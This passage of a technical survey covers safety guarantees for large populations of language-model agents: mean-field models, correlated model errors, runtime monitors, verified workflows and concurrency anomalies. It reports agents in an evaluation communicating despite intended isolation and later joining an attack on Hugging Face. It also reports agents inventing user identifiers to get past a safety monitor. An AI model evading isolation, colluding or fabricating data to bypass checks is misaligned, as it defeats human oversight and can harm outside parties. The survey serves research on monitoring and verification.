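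Most of the error came from $h$. The calibration claims had an average $h$ equivalent to a 72% chance of a correct answer before any messages, but the four claims in the debates had only a 54% to 63% chance. With the right values of $h$, the same theory reproduced the results. The wording of a claim largely determined $h$, and these agents drifted towards affirming claims as worded. When Fukushima negated the four claims, the groups affirmed the negated versions instead. An operator could therefore move a tipping point by rewording a product description.

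With a second model, Qwen3 8B, Fukushima measured $h$ for each claim separately. The theory then correctly predicted whether a tipping point existed in 15 of 16 conditions, and the predicted positions were off by 4 percentage points on average. Fukushima calculated the final predictions after the debates but used only data from single agents. This is the best evidence so far that single-agent measurements can locate a group's tipping point, though the debates were short and the models small. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) uses identical agents on a square grid to separate conformity from built-in bias and to look for phase transitions.

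### Allowing a set of drifts at a jump

When the response of the whole population does jump, mathematicians can replace the differential equation with a differential inclusion. An equation gives one drift at each point, whereas an inclusion allows a set of them. Nicolas Gast and Bruno Gaujal developed limits of this kind for Markov chains. *A birth-death model of ageing* (2018) restates a theorem in which a chain with ever smaller steps approaches the solutions of

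$$\frac{dx}{dt} \in F(x)$$

where $F(x)$ contains every drift that the chain can have arbitrarily close to $x$, and all the averages of those drifts. Away from a jump, this set has only one member and the inclusion is an ordinary equation.

Suppose the drift in the share of agents bidding jumps when that share reaches 15%. If the share rises by one percentage point per step below 15% and falls by two points per step above it, it settles at 15%. The set of drifts there runs from $-2$ to $+1$ and so includes zero. In a finite market, the share would hover around 15%, spending about two thirds of its time just below it. If the drift has the same sign on both sides, the share passes through 15%.

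The difficult case is a drift that points away from the jump, for example when the share falls by one point per step below 15% and rises by two above it. From exactly 15%, the share may fall, rise, or wait for any length of time and then do either. If it rises, it crosses the operator's 20% limit less than three steps after leaving 15%. From any other starting point, there is only one solution. *Multi-agent interaction and nonlinear Markov games* (2019) proves that a large population of agents with two local states follows the inclusion's only solution unless it starts exactly at such a point.

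The differential inclusion doesn't assign probabilities to its paths, so it can't support a probability of 0.99 if some of them break the limit. The theorem also covers only what happens as the step size approaches zero, and gives no error bound for 1,000 agents. A prover can recover an error bound if the drift drops as the share rises through the jump, because two markets on either side then move closer together. If the drift jumps up instead, they move apart at a speed that doesn't shrink with the gap between them, and the usual argument fails. *Constant Step Stochastic Approximations Involving Differential Inclusions* (2016) studies long runs, but its results require a separate stability condition on the chain.

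The theorem also requires small steps. It can apply if agents act one at a time, because each action then moves the share by 0.001. Under the original 60-bidder rule, more than 900 agents can start bidding in the same step, so no limit of small steps describes the market.

An inclusion can handle an uncertain switching point. If the operator knows only that the upward leap lies somewhere between 10% and 18%, the prover allows both drifts throughout that range. This covers the real behaviour wherever the switch lies, but it also allows solutions that leap upward from 10%. A market that reaches 10% therefore no longer has a guarantee, even if the real switch is at 18%.

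### Drawing boundaries at known switching points

If the operator knows exactly where the agents switch, the prover can build that boundary into the model, as Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate did with the thermostat's thresholds. This is even easier with bidders because they come in whole numbers, so markets with 59 and 60 bidders are already separate states. With three local states, a computer can calculate the breach probability exactly from the 501,501 combinations of counts, without a Lipschitz constant. Under the 60-bidder rule, the calculation would correctly show that a breach is almost certain.

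This only works for very simple agents. The word game has 1,365 possible memories, so for 1,000 agents the number of possible combinations of counts has about 700 digits. The prover would have to merge states, and the resulting error would again depend on how sharply the agents respond.

The bigger obstacle is finding the switching points. If an agent switches exactly once as the number of rivals rises from 0 to 999, and nothing else affects its choice, ten tests are enough to find the switching point, since each test halves the range. But a language-model agent's threshold may also depend on the rest of its transcript. Twenty yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent lost the last auction, give more than a million situations, and each needs its own search because any situation left out might contain a jump. If the agent chooses randomly, every test also needs many repetitions.

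Differences between agents can smooth the total response, but not always enough to keep errors from growing. If the thresholds of 1,000 agents are spread evenly between 40 and 140 bidders, each extra bidder sets off about ten more at the next step. The response no longer jumps, but its Lipschitz constant is about 10, so an error can grow tenfold in one step. Spreading the thresholds evenly from 0 to 1,000 would reduce the constant to about 1. Agents that run on the same model may have similar thresholds even if they have different owners.

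### Proving which attractor the population reaches

For a smooth market with two attractors, the prover can try to show that the market starts on the safe side of the tipping point and stays there. A much stronger guarantee is available when the limiting system has a single long-run state and returns to it exponentially fast. Cohen and Huffman (2025) prove in *Uniform-in-Time Convergence Rates to a Nonlinear Markov Chain* that the error in average behaviour is then of order $1/N$ at all times. No such bound is possible when a finite market can eventually tip while the limiting system stays on the safe side, so the guarantee for that market can only cover a stated length of time.

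The room for error may be very small. In the market with a tipping point at 20%, the pull back towards 5% is strongest when 12% of the agents are bidding. At that level, about ten of the 1,000 agents start bidding at each step and about twelve stop, a net loss of 1.9. If two more agents start bidding at each step than the model predicts, the real market has neither a resting point near 5% nor a tipping point. Its share of bidders rises slowly from the start and passes 20% after about 400 steps. The operator therefore has to know the rate of new bids when 12% are bidding to within about 18%, but a market resting near 5% almost never reaches that level.

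More local states make the boundary harder to describe. In the marketplace it is one number, but in the word game it is a surface in a space with 1,364 dimensions. A prover who knows the starting point doesn't need to describe the whole surface. They can follow the curve from the start until it is close to an attractor, show that the error stays smaller than the distance to the boundary, and then use the attractor's stability. However, the error bound can grow very quickly along the curve. With a Lipschitz constant of 3, the factor in Grönwall's lemma reaches about $10^{13}$ after ten units of time. To get a useful bound, the prover would have to use the direction of the drift along the path.

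Operators can also watch for slower recovery from disturbances, a warning sign that an attractor may be close to disappearing. When a population recovers more slowly, its states at successive steps are more alike. *Human Values Matter* (2026) uses this similarity, called autocorrelation, to compare simulated communities of language-model agents that hold different values. Autocorrelation was 0.985 in one condition and 0.958 in another, so a disturbance takes about 46 steps to halve in the first and about 16 in the second.

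Slower recovery from small disturbances can fail completely as a warning sign when the agents' response jumps. Agents following the 60-bidder rule bid exactly as they would without it until 60 agents bid at once. Before then, the share of agents bidding recovers from small disturbances at the same speed whether the trigger is 60 bidders or 100, and the record contains no evidence that a trigger exists.

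## What a model estimated from deployed agents leaves out

Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate could calculate a thermostat's transition probabilities because it follows a known equation. A marketplace operator has no such equation for a language-model agent, so the operator has to estimate how likely an agent is to bid by watching agents in each situation and counting their bids. Any bound computed afterwards depends on those counts.

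Hoeffding's inequality gives the cost. If $n$ independent observations produce the estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$, then

$$\mathbb{P}\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

For an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05. That requires $n \ge \ln(40)/(2 \times 0.01^2)$, or about 18,400 observations for one probability. The earlier figure of 6,100 observations per situation was lower because it was calculated for a probability near 0.05, where counts vary less, while Hoeffding's inequality holds for any $p$.

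An error of 0.01 can still be too large. In the market with a tipping point at 20%, two extra bidders per step were enough to remove the resting point near 5%. This corresponds to an error of about 0.002 in each idle agent's probability of bidding. Getting below that error takes 25 times as many observations as an error of 0.01 does, or about 461,000, although a normal approximation suggests that about 11,000 would be enough for a probability this low. The operator needs to collect these observations while 12% of agents are bidding, but this market almost never reaches that level by itself.

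Published models of real agents use far less data. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) builds Markov chains from records of language-model agents at work. It describes each state by a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on or the agent is in the kitchen. In its household example, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of 184 observed transitions from one state, an estimated probability of 16.85%. For a sample of this size, Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of 10 percentage points either way.

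Memory multiplies the number of observations needed. If a buying agent's next move depends on its last five states, there are $3^5 = 243$ histories to sample. Estimating all their transition probabilities to within 0.01, with 95% confidence overall, takes about 12.5 million observations. A run of 100 steps with 1,000 agents supplies 100,000 observations, and most of them will come from a few common histories.

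*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) measured how long such memory lasts in one case. When a DeepSeek model updated an attitude after a series of encounters, earlier encounters still had 47% of the weight of the current one, though their effect faded within a few encounters. A chain that records only the present attitude would therefore be wrong, but adding a short history would be enough. If a buying agent keeps written notes, earlier encounters may affect it for much longer.

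### When the agents change

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that every observation comes from the same distribution, and the guarantee assumes that the agents in the live market follow that distribution too. If an owner installs a new model or rewrites the prompt, the agent's distribution changes. The old observations don't bound the size of the change, so that agent needs new data.

Small changes in wording can have large effects. Itkin rebuilt EconAgent, a simulated economy in which each household is a language-model agent that decides every month whether to work and how much to spend. The economy's Phillips correlation, which measures how unemployment and inflation move together, was −0.43 when the prompt gave the inflation figure in plain language and +0.04 when it gave the same figure in more dramatic language. Asking the model to reason first produced correlations of −0.73 and −0.66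 for the two wordings, and related models given a reasoning prompt produced −0.78 and −0.84.

If only some owners update their agents, the old model's predictions may still be close. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 buying agents change and no agent reacts to any other. The share of agents that bid can then differ from the old model's prediction by at most 3 percentage points. If agents do react to each other, a change in 30 of them can alter the behaviour of many more.

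### Agents that make the same mistake

Even with perfect estimates for each agent, the operator may not know how the whole population varies. Let $X_i$ be 1 if agent $i$ is bidding and 0 otherwise. If each agent bids with probability $p$, the variance of $X_i$ is $p(1-p)$. If any two agents have correlation $\rho$, their covariance is $\rho\,p(1-p)$. The share bidding, $b$, is the average of the $X_i$, so its variance adds up $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances and divides by $N^2$:

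$$\operatorname{Var}(b) = \frac{N\,p(1-p) + N(N-1)\,\rho\,p(1-p)}{N^2} = p(1-p)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

The second term in the brackets shrinks as the population grows, but $\rho$ stays.

Suppose the 1,000 buying agents each bid with probability 0.1. If their bids are independent, the share of agents that bid has a standard deviation of 0.0095, so the 20% limit is about ten standard deviations above the mean. If $\rho = 0.1$, the standard deviation is 0.095, so the limit is only about one standard deviation above the mean. The standard deviation would still be 0.095 with a million agents.

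The chance of a breach also depends on the form of the correlation. In one market, all agents bid together at about one step in 91, perhaps because of a faulty price feed, and at other steps each bids independently with probability 0.09. In another, the common bidding probability varies from step to step, following a beta distribution with mean 0.1. Both markets can have $p = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, but the first breaks the limit at about 1% of steps and the second at about 14%. Over 100 steps, the first has about a 67% chance of a breach and the second is almost certain to have one.

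An operator can estimate $\rho$ by comparing how much the share varies with how much it would vary if the agents were independent. In the first market, however, a record of 50 steps has a 58% chance of containing no common shock, and the agents would then look independent. The operator also has to compare steps with similar conditions, because mixing different conditions can inflate the estimate. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) warns of the same problem with repeated answers from a language model, where pooling correct and incorrect answers makes the correlation look much larger than it is.

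Correlation also makes data less valuable. In variance, $N$ correlated agents are equivalent to

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.1$, 1,000 agents count as about ten. If they were independent, watching all of them for 19 steps would supply the 18,400 observations for one probability. With this correlation it would take about 1,860 steps, even if conditions at different steps were independent.

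### How correlated language models are

If the share were normally distributed, the operator could tolerate a correlation of only about 0.007. Measured correlations between the errors of different language models are much higher. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on three sets of 1,000 questions about what one text implies about another. The average correlation between two models' errors was between 0.33 and 0.39, so the nine models provided only 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. On one set, all nine were wrong on the same 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question.

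*SynthAVE* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.36 among 21 automated judges used for online shopping data, with 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. A marketplace of agents with $\rho = 0.36$ would have about the same variance as three independent agents, however many owners the agents had.

Other researchers measure how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 60% among 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with the third expected if errors were random. When both were wrong, more accurate models agreed more often, even if they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a rate of 87%, and a majority vote of its 15 models does worse than the best single model.

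Part of this agreement comes from wrong answers that attract almost every model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this, using 38 models and ten benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the corrected agreement between two models averages roughly 0.09 to 0.17, depending on how different their writing is. The correction helps explain the agreement, but it matters less to a marketplace operator, because a price that attracts every agent can break the limit whatever the reason.

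None of these numbers can go directly into the marketplace formula. The tested models all answered the same question, while buying agents have different budgets and shop for different goods, which probably lowers the correlation. But the agents' owners may prefer the same few models, which would raise it.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) made the measurement closest to a market in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining part had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging over any number of models could not bring it below 0.010, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.5 between models. More capable models were more correlated, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. Seven models give only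 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence for both comparisons is weaker than it looks.

Ross and colleagues split the part that agents share into two. One part comes from the model family and the other from the environment. If a population has $F$ equally large, independent families, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{F} + \sigma_p^2 + \frac{\sigma_\xi^2}{N}$$

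where $\sigma_a^2$ is the part shared within a family, $\sigma_p^2$ the part shared by everyone and $\sigma_\xi^2$ the part specific to each agent. Spreading the buyers over four families would cut the first term to a quarter. It would do nothing about a faulty price feed that all of them read.

In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same false commentary, which claimed that the asset's displayed value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the price was five to seven times further from the true value than when traders bought and sold at random. Without the commentary, the same agents had kept the price closer to the true value than the random traders did. A limit on crowding is harder to meet even when the agents are right, because a real bargain can lead them all to buy at once.

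Agents might avoid this by deliberately bidding at different times. But in the experiments in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models were much better than people at choosing the same action as a partner and much worse at choosing a different one.

### When one average agent can stand in for all

Itkin's study mainly aimed to replace expensive language-model agents with simple rules. Each rule has 2 to 12 parameters, fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand answers from a language model, and a laptop can then simulate a population of any size. Itkin argues that whether this works depends mostly on what each agent observes.

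Suppose agent $i$ has a numerical state $x_i$, and every agent observes the same population average $g$. Each agent updates by

$$x_i(t+1) = a\,x_i(t) + f(g(t)) + \xi_i(t)$$

where the $\xi_i$ are independent noise with mean zero. Now average over all agents. Since everyone observes the same $g$, the term $f(g)$ is the same for all of them, and the expected next average is exactly $a\,g + f(g)$. One equation for the average agent therefore gives the correct expectation, even if $f$ is sharply curved, and the noise around it shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$.

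The result is exact for only one step. Over a longer run, Itkin's bound multiplies each error by a Lipschitz constant at every step, as in Grönwall's lemma. The result also holds only if the agents share the same $f$ and have no relevant memory beyond $x_i$.

The error stops shrinking with $N$ when separate communities observe different things. Suppose the buyers belong to $B$ equally large communities, and each community's information about the share bidding is off by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the agents' response is a straight line with slope $s$, the average agent's prediction is wrong by a typical amount of

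$$|s|\,\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi B}}$$

In the copying marketplace, the slope is 0.5. With ten communities and $\sigma = 0.04$, the predicted probability that an idle agent bids is off by about half a percentage point, whether there are 1,000 agents or a million. More communities reduce the error, and so does modelling each one separately.

When agents respond to the market along a curve, the effects of their misreadings don't average out, even if each agent misreads independently. In the market with the 20% tipping point, the probability of bidding rises with the square of the observed share. The average of a square is larger than the square of the average, so misreadings increase bidding even if they are right on average. With a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, they cause just over two extra agents to start bidding at each step when 12% are bidding, which is enough to remove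 the resting point near 5%.

Itkin tested these predictions by fitting two responses to a DeepSeek model's decisions, one for spending and one for working, and feeding them different kinds of information. All five predictions held for the spending response, which is nearly straight. Two failed for the working response, which is strongly curved, and Itkin afterwards traced both failures to the curvature. The main predictions about shared and community information held for 12 of 13 sets of answers from five companies' models.

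The comparisons with published simulations were more mixed:

| Simulation | Published result | Itkin's simple agents |
|---|---|---|
| EconAgent, Phillips correlation | −0.62 | −0.67 with one DeepSeek model |
| Smallville, agents who hear about a party | 13 of 25 | 11.4 of 25 |
| LLMTraveler, travel time compared with equilibrium | within 10% for most models | 4.7% above |
| TwinMarket, large price jumps | present | absent at moderate price impact |

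The EconAgent match depended on the model and prompt. For Smallville, Itkin didn't have the original network of acquaintances, and other plausible networks gave results ranging from 7 to 19 agents. EconAgent also reproduces Okun's law, a relation between unemployment and output. Itkin shows that households that work or rest at random reproduce it too, so that match provides no evidence about the agents.

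TwinMarket matters most for a guarantee. The simple traders reacted to trends and to other traders in the same directions as the language models, but the market produced almost no extreme price changes. Those changes appeared only when Itkin increased how strongly trades move prices, which can't be inferred from the agents' answers. A model can reproduce average behaviour well and still miss the rare events that the operator's 99% requirement is about.

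Population size can also change how each agent behaves. When GPT-4o reads a list of other agents' opinions, its response to a slight majority weakens as the list gets longer. A response measured in a group of 50 may therefore not hold in a group of 1,000. In Itkin's test, the weakening disappeared when the prompt included the totals, so a marketplace that displays the number of bidders may be easier to model than one that lists them.

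### A channel outside the model

A model that assumes agents are isolated has no transitions that depend on messages between them. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that were meant to be fully isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated anyway, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the records at OpenAI.

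The hacking incident that Franco and Gershenson recount shows how an estimate can miss a channel. A tester who observed each agent completely alone would never have seen one join a group project, because there would have been no group to join. More of these observations would have made the estimate more precise without revealing the missing transition. METR found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone.

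The isolation depended on the agents' shared infrastructure, so no test of an agent's answers could have confirmed it. The investigators also say that their data missed a small part of the communication, so even a detailed record compiled afterwards may not include every channel.

The marketplace operator can only guess how likely it is that the model is missing a channel. If a breach can't be ruled out when a channel is missing, even a 2% chance of a missing channel lowers the guaranteed probability of avoiding a breach to below 0.99.

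### Repairing the guarantee

Mean-field theory can include common noise if the prover knows its source. If the source is a price feed, for example, then for any fixed history of the feed the agents' remaining randomness is independent and averages out as before. The share then follows a curve that depends on that history, and the chance of a breach is the chance that the feed produces a history whose curve crosses 20%.

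This restores a correct probability, though it may be low. In the market where everyone bids at one step in 91, the chance of a run without a breach is only about 33%. To meet the requirement, such shocks must occur at no more than about one step in 10,000. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 steps without a shock, and adding agents wouldn't reduce that number because they all experience the same shocks.

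An interval Markov decision process accounts for uncertain estimates by using ranges of probabilities, and a worst-case guarantee can cover every value in those ranges. If the ranges are wide enough to include the probabilities for the next version of a model, the guarantee still holds after the update. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses related models to learn monitors that approach an ideal one as data accumulates.

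But a range for each agent doesn't limit how agents behave together. If all we know is that each buyer bids with probability 0.1, 201 of them could bid together at nearly half of all steps, with nobody bidding at the others. Adding up the risk at each step can guarantee the 20% limit over 100 steps without any assumption about dependence, but only if each buyer bids no more than about once in 50,000 steps.

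The operator can also test the model's assumptions while the market runs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a method that fits a Markov chain to half of an agent system's records and compares it with the other half. One check tests whether knowing the previous state as well as the present one improves the predictions enough to justify a larger model. Another compares how long the chain and the real system take to succeed. The fitted chain passed on all seven collections of controlled records. Its largest error in the probability of success by a given step was 0.053, but the marketplace operator needs a total error below 0.01. The method has not yet been tried on raw records from two widely used agent benchmarks.

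Tests of this kind may detect a model update quickly, but correlation between agents' choices slows detection. Suppose an update raises an idle agent's probability of bidding from 0.05 to 0.06. If about 950 idle agents choose independently, ten steps are enough to put the observed bidding rate 4.5 standard deviations above the old rate. If their choices have a correlation of 0.1, reaching the same deviation takes nearly 1,000 steps, ten times the length of the run.

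A monitor can also act on its predictions. The monitor built by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues estimates the probability that an agent will stay safe and intervenes when that probability falls too low. With household agents, prompting the agent again reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the completed tasks. Stopping the agent under stricter settings reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agents completed fewer tasks. On the marketplace, a monitor could trip the circuit breaker when the model no longer fits the agents' behaviour, as long as the breaker acts in time.

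## Verifying the rules around the agents

Some guarantees need no estimate of how agents behave. The operator assumes that a language model may output anything, then verifies the ordinary software that decides which outputs take effect. A buying agent may ask to spend a million pounds, but no money moves unless the payment software allows it. Shields apply this idea to one agent's actions, but the same idea can also protect something that a whole population of agents shares.

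### Searching every path through a workflow

Many developers build an agent around a workflow, a graph that specifies which steps may follow each step. *AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) treats the workflow as a finite-state machine and assumes that the language model inside it may take any next step the graph allows, so the proof has to cover every choice.

Suppose a buying agent's workflow has six steps: start, browse, compare, get approval, buy and finish. After browsing, the agent may compare offers or get its owner's approval. Comparing leads back to browsing, and approval leads to buying. After buying, the agent browses again or finishes. A developer has also added a shortcut from comparing to buying, meant for cheap goods.

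The rule is that every purchase needs its own approval. An automaton with three states can track this: "no approval in hand", "approval in hand" and "rule broken". An approval moves it from "no approval in hand" to "approval in hand", and a purchase then moves it back. A purchase with no approval in hand moves it permanently to "rule broken".

The checker runs the workflow and the automaton side by side. It begins with the pair (start, no approval in hand), lists every pair reachable in one step, then in two, and continues until nothing new appears. With the shortcut, it reaches "rule broken" along the path start, browse, compare, buy, and prints that path so the developer can see what to fix. Without the shortcut, the search ends after six pairs, none of which includes "rule broken". Every possible run stays within those six pairs, so no run of any length can break the rule.

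Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) automate this search in *Agentproof*. Their tool extracts the graph from programs written in four common agent frameworks and checks graphs of up to 5,000 steps in under a second. Of 18 workflows they wrote themselves, 27% had structural defects, such as a step with no way out, and 55% failed a rule requiring human approval. These rates are evidence that the tool finds defects, but not of how common the defects are in real products.

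The tool's basic approval check only tests whether the graph contains a human step anywhere, so the workflow with the shortcut would pass. A stricter optional check deletes every human step and tests whether the agent can still reach a sensitive tool, so it would catch the shortcut.

The proof also assumes that the extracted graph matches what the software runs. If an agent can add steps during a run, somebody has to check the new graph too. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, most deployed agents plan as they go, so there is no finished graph to check in advance.

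Fang's published results come from recorded runs instead. The method gave the right verdict on 13 of 15 synthetic scenarios, compared with 12 for a method that checked one large contract. A one-scenario lead is too small to mean much. Unlike the search above, checking recorded runs can reveal past violations but can't rule out future ones.

### A budget that any number of agents can share

Suppose the 1,000 buying agents share a budget $B$, and every purchase has to go through one operation. For a price $x$, the software checks that $x$ is at least zero and no more than the balance. If so, it subtracts $x$ from the balance and releases the payment. Otherwise, it refuses the purchase. It does this in one indivisible step, so no other purchase can begin until it has finished.

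Let $s$ be the total spent and $m$ the remaining balance. At the start, $s = 0$ and $m = B$. Each accepted purchase raises $s$ by $x$ and lowers $m$ by $x$, and the check keeps $m$ from going below zero. At every moment, therefore,

$$s + m = B \quad\text{and}\quad m \ge 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s \le B$$

The argument doesn't depend on $N$ or on how the agents choose, so the limit holds for any number of agents, even if they all copy one another, react to the same faulty price feed or switch to a new model overnight. Parameterised model checking also gives results for every population size, but here a few lines of arithmetic are enough.

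The proof depends on the software checking that $x$ is at least zero. Without this check, an agent could submit a purchase of −£100 and add £100 to the balance. The proof also assumes that the agents have no other way to pay and that the seller charges exactly $x$.

The 20% limit on bidding can work the same way. For 1,000 agents, the software issues 200 permits, and an agent must hold one for as long as its bid stands, so no more than 200 can bid at once. However, 200 agents could keep their permits forever and shut everyone else out, just as one agent could spend the whole budget on its first purchase. The proof shows only that nothing forbidden happens, so an operator who also wants every agent to get a turn needs a separate rule.

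### When two agents read the balance first

The guarantee fails if the software lets agents read the balance, think, and then write back a new one. Suppose £1,000 is left:

| What happens | Recorded balance | Actually spent |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's agent reads £1,000 | £1,000 | £0 |
| Bob's agent reads £1,000 | £1,000 | £0 |
| Ann's agent pays £700 and writes £300 | £300 | £700 |
| Bob's agent pays £600 and writes £400 | £400 | £1,300 |

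Each agent checked that it could afford its purchase, but together they overspent by £300. The record still shows a balance of £400, so a third agent can overspend further. If all 1,000 agents read the balance before any of them updates it, they can spend up to 1,000 times what is left.

Database engineers have known about this problem, called a lost update, for decades. Language-model agents make it much more likely because they take so long between reading and writing. If purchases arrive at random, about one per second, a program that takes 10 milliseconds between the two steps has a 1% chance that another purchase arrives in between. For an agent that takes ten seconds, the chance is above 99.99%.

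In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) studies such failures in a model where each agent reads shared data, generates its output, and then writes. Suppose an agent reads that a trip is on 14 June and starts drafting a flight booking. Meanwhile the user moves the trip to 21 June, and the agent books the old date. Khan calls this stale generation. It can happen even when the write is a single indivisible step, because the agent decided what to write before the data changed.

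The paper defines three more anomalies of this kind. An agent may plan to use a tool that has disappeared by the time it acts, it may build on another agent's plan that a supervisor later withdraws, or its outside actions may take effect in the wrong order. For each anomaly, a model checker found an example with only two agents and at most four operations.

Khan then wrote software that prevents these failures and proved it correct with Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. One version locks the data an agent has read until the agent finishes. Another lets agents work at the same time but rejects a write if anything the agent read has changed. Both provably prevent stale generation. A third version skips the check for changed data when an operation writes nothing, and it let through stale results in 3% of cases on one task.

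In 300 sessions with GPT-4o, stale generation occurred in 1%, 35% or 100% of sessions, depending on the task. Khan designed the tasks at both extremes to produce those results, so the figures are a poor guide to how often it happens in practice. Khan provides better evidence that the wider problem is real by reproducing a lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, and finding actions that took effect out of order in the widely used LangGraph framework.

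Rejecting outdated writes added about 8% to the number of tokens on one task. Locking raised costs by a factor of up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A large population sharing one balance would be slowed far more. If each agent thinks for ten seconds, either method allows at most one purchase every ten seconds, because each purchase changes the balance that all the other agents have read. At that rate, a thousand purchases would take nearly three hours.

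The single-step debit avoids this delay. After an agent has finished thinking, the debit checks only that the balance is large enough, not that it is unchanged, so all 1,000 agents can think at the same time. An agent may still choose an expensive item because it read an old balance, but total spending can't exceed the budget.

Khan's proofs assume that a model's input fully determines its output, which is rarely true in deployment. The detector reports stale generation when an agent has read a value that another agent has since changed. A model whose output varies randomly might have produced the same output even if it had read the new value, so a reported anomaly doesn't always mean that the outdated data changed the outcome.

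### What current tools prove, block or predict

A proof made in advance covers every run the model allows. Enforcement blocks forbidden actions while the agents work, and prediction estimates how likely a violation is. The published percentages for these tools can look alike even though they measure very different things.

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) proves properties of workflows in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. One layer of its library checks the workflow's graph, for example that no step reads a variable before an earlier step has produced it. Another layer gives each step conditions that must hold before and after it, and proves that every step's requirements follow from what earlier steps establish. This proof assumes that the language model can do what a step asks whenever the step's requirements hold, so it shows that the plan is consistent,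 not that the model will carry it out. A further layer looks for failed steps in actual runs, partly by asking another language model to judge them.

The researchers compared workflows on 50 hard software problems and 100 questions about AI papers, using five language models. Workflows that passed verification outperformed those that failed it by 14.80% on the software problems and 9.07% on the questions. Some of this difference may exist because better-written workflows are more likely to pass. Revising the workflows after failed runs added another 7.47% on the software problems. This gain is harder to credit to verification, because the method could use feedback from the tests before retrying the same problem.

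Enforcement can also apply to messages between agents. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, check each message against the rules of a negotiation before delivering it. They state that this does not prove anything about all possible negotiations. In 30 trials per condition, agents following a structured protocol always reached a deal. Without one, the two models tested reached a deal in about 97% and 93% of trials, which is one and two fewer deals. Checking the messages made the outcomes less variable. A third task, dividing goods among three parties, succeeded in 4.2% of trials.

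Their auction experiment shows that message checks can't enforce truthful bidding. Under the auction's rules, a bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it. One model did so in all 30 trials, but the other in only one. A checker can reject a badly formed bid, but it can't compare a bid with the agent's valuation, which is private.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes runtime monitoring as the most mature approach. AgentSpec checks each action against hand-written rules, which takes milliseconds per rule, and it prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents. Agent-C restricts the model's output during generation so that every tool call obeys the rules. It raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100%.

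These guarantees cover only the next step or the next few. A monitor might allow an agent to pay a non-refundable deposit and then block the final payment because the total is too high. Both decisions follow the rules, but the owner loses the deposit.

The predictive monitor ProbGuard, described earlier, warned of violations by self-driving cars up to 15.84 seconds in advance without false alarms. *AgentGuard* (2025) updates a Markov decision process while the agent runs and uses it to recalculate the probability of failure. These predictions are useful for alerting a human, but they depend on the same kind of estimated model as the guarantees in the previous section.

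*Toward Safe LLM Agents* gives its lowest certainty rating to the evidence for AgentSpec, Agent-C, ProbGuard and Agentproof, mostly because each result comes from one or two studies in narrow settings. It also reports that neither AgentSpec nor ProbGuard has results for more than one agent.

### Where verified rules fall short

Verification depends on correctly written rules, and language models do not yet write them reliably. On a benchmark that asks for planning problems in a formal language, GPT-4o produced valid syntax 96.1% of the time but the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. For temporal logic, one tool got between 44.4% and 86.11% right, depending on how it resolved ambiguities. On the marketplace, a translator could turn "every purchase needs an approval" into "an approval comes before the first purchase". The checker would then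 accept a workflow in which a single approval covers a thousand purchases, because that workflow obeys the mistranslated rule.

Blocking unsafe actions can also leave agents unable to do their jobs. In one study of customer-service tasks, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. When the monitor blocked them, they often invented user identifiers to get past the checks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* suggests, as an untested explanation, that refusals put agents in situations they rarely met in training.

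No other team has reproduced those numbers, and the study used two fairly small models. The effect on task performance may also depend on how the rules work. Agent-C raised GPT-5's task score from 66.1% to 70.6% because it produces a permitted action in place of a forbidden one and doesn't leave the agent stuck.

Verification is harder when agents have different owners. The shared budget works because one operator runs the payment software. If owners can pay sellers directly, the proof doesn't cover those payments. An owner may also verify a workflow but be unwilling to show it to anyone else. The operator then needs evidence that the proof applies to the agent that is actually running.

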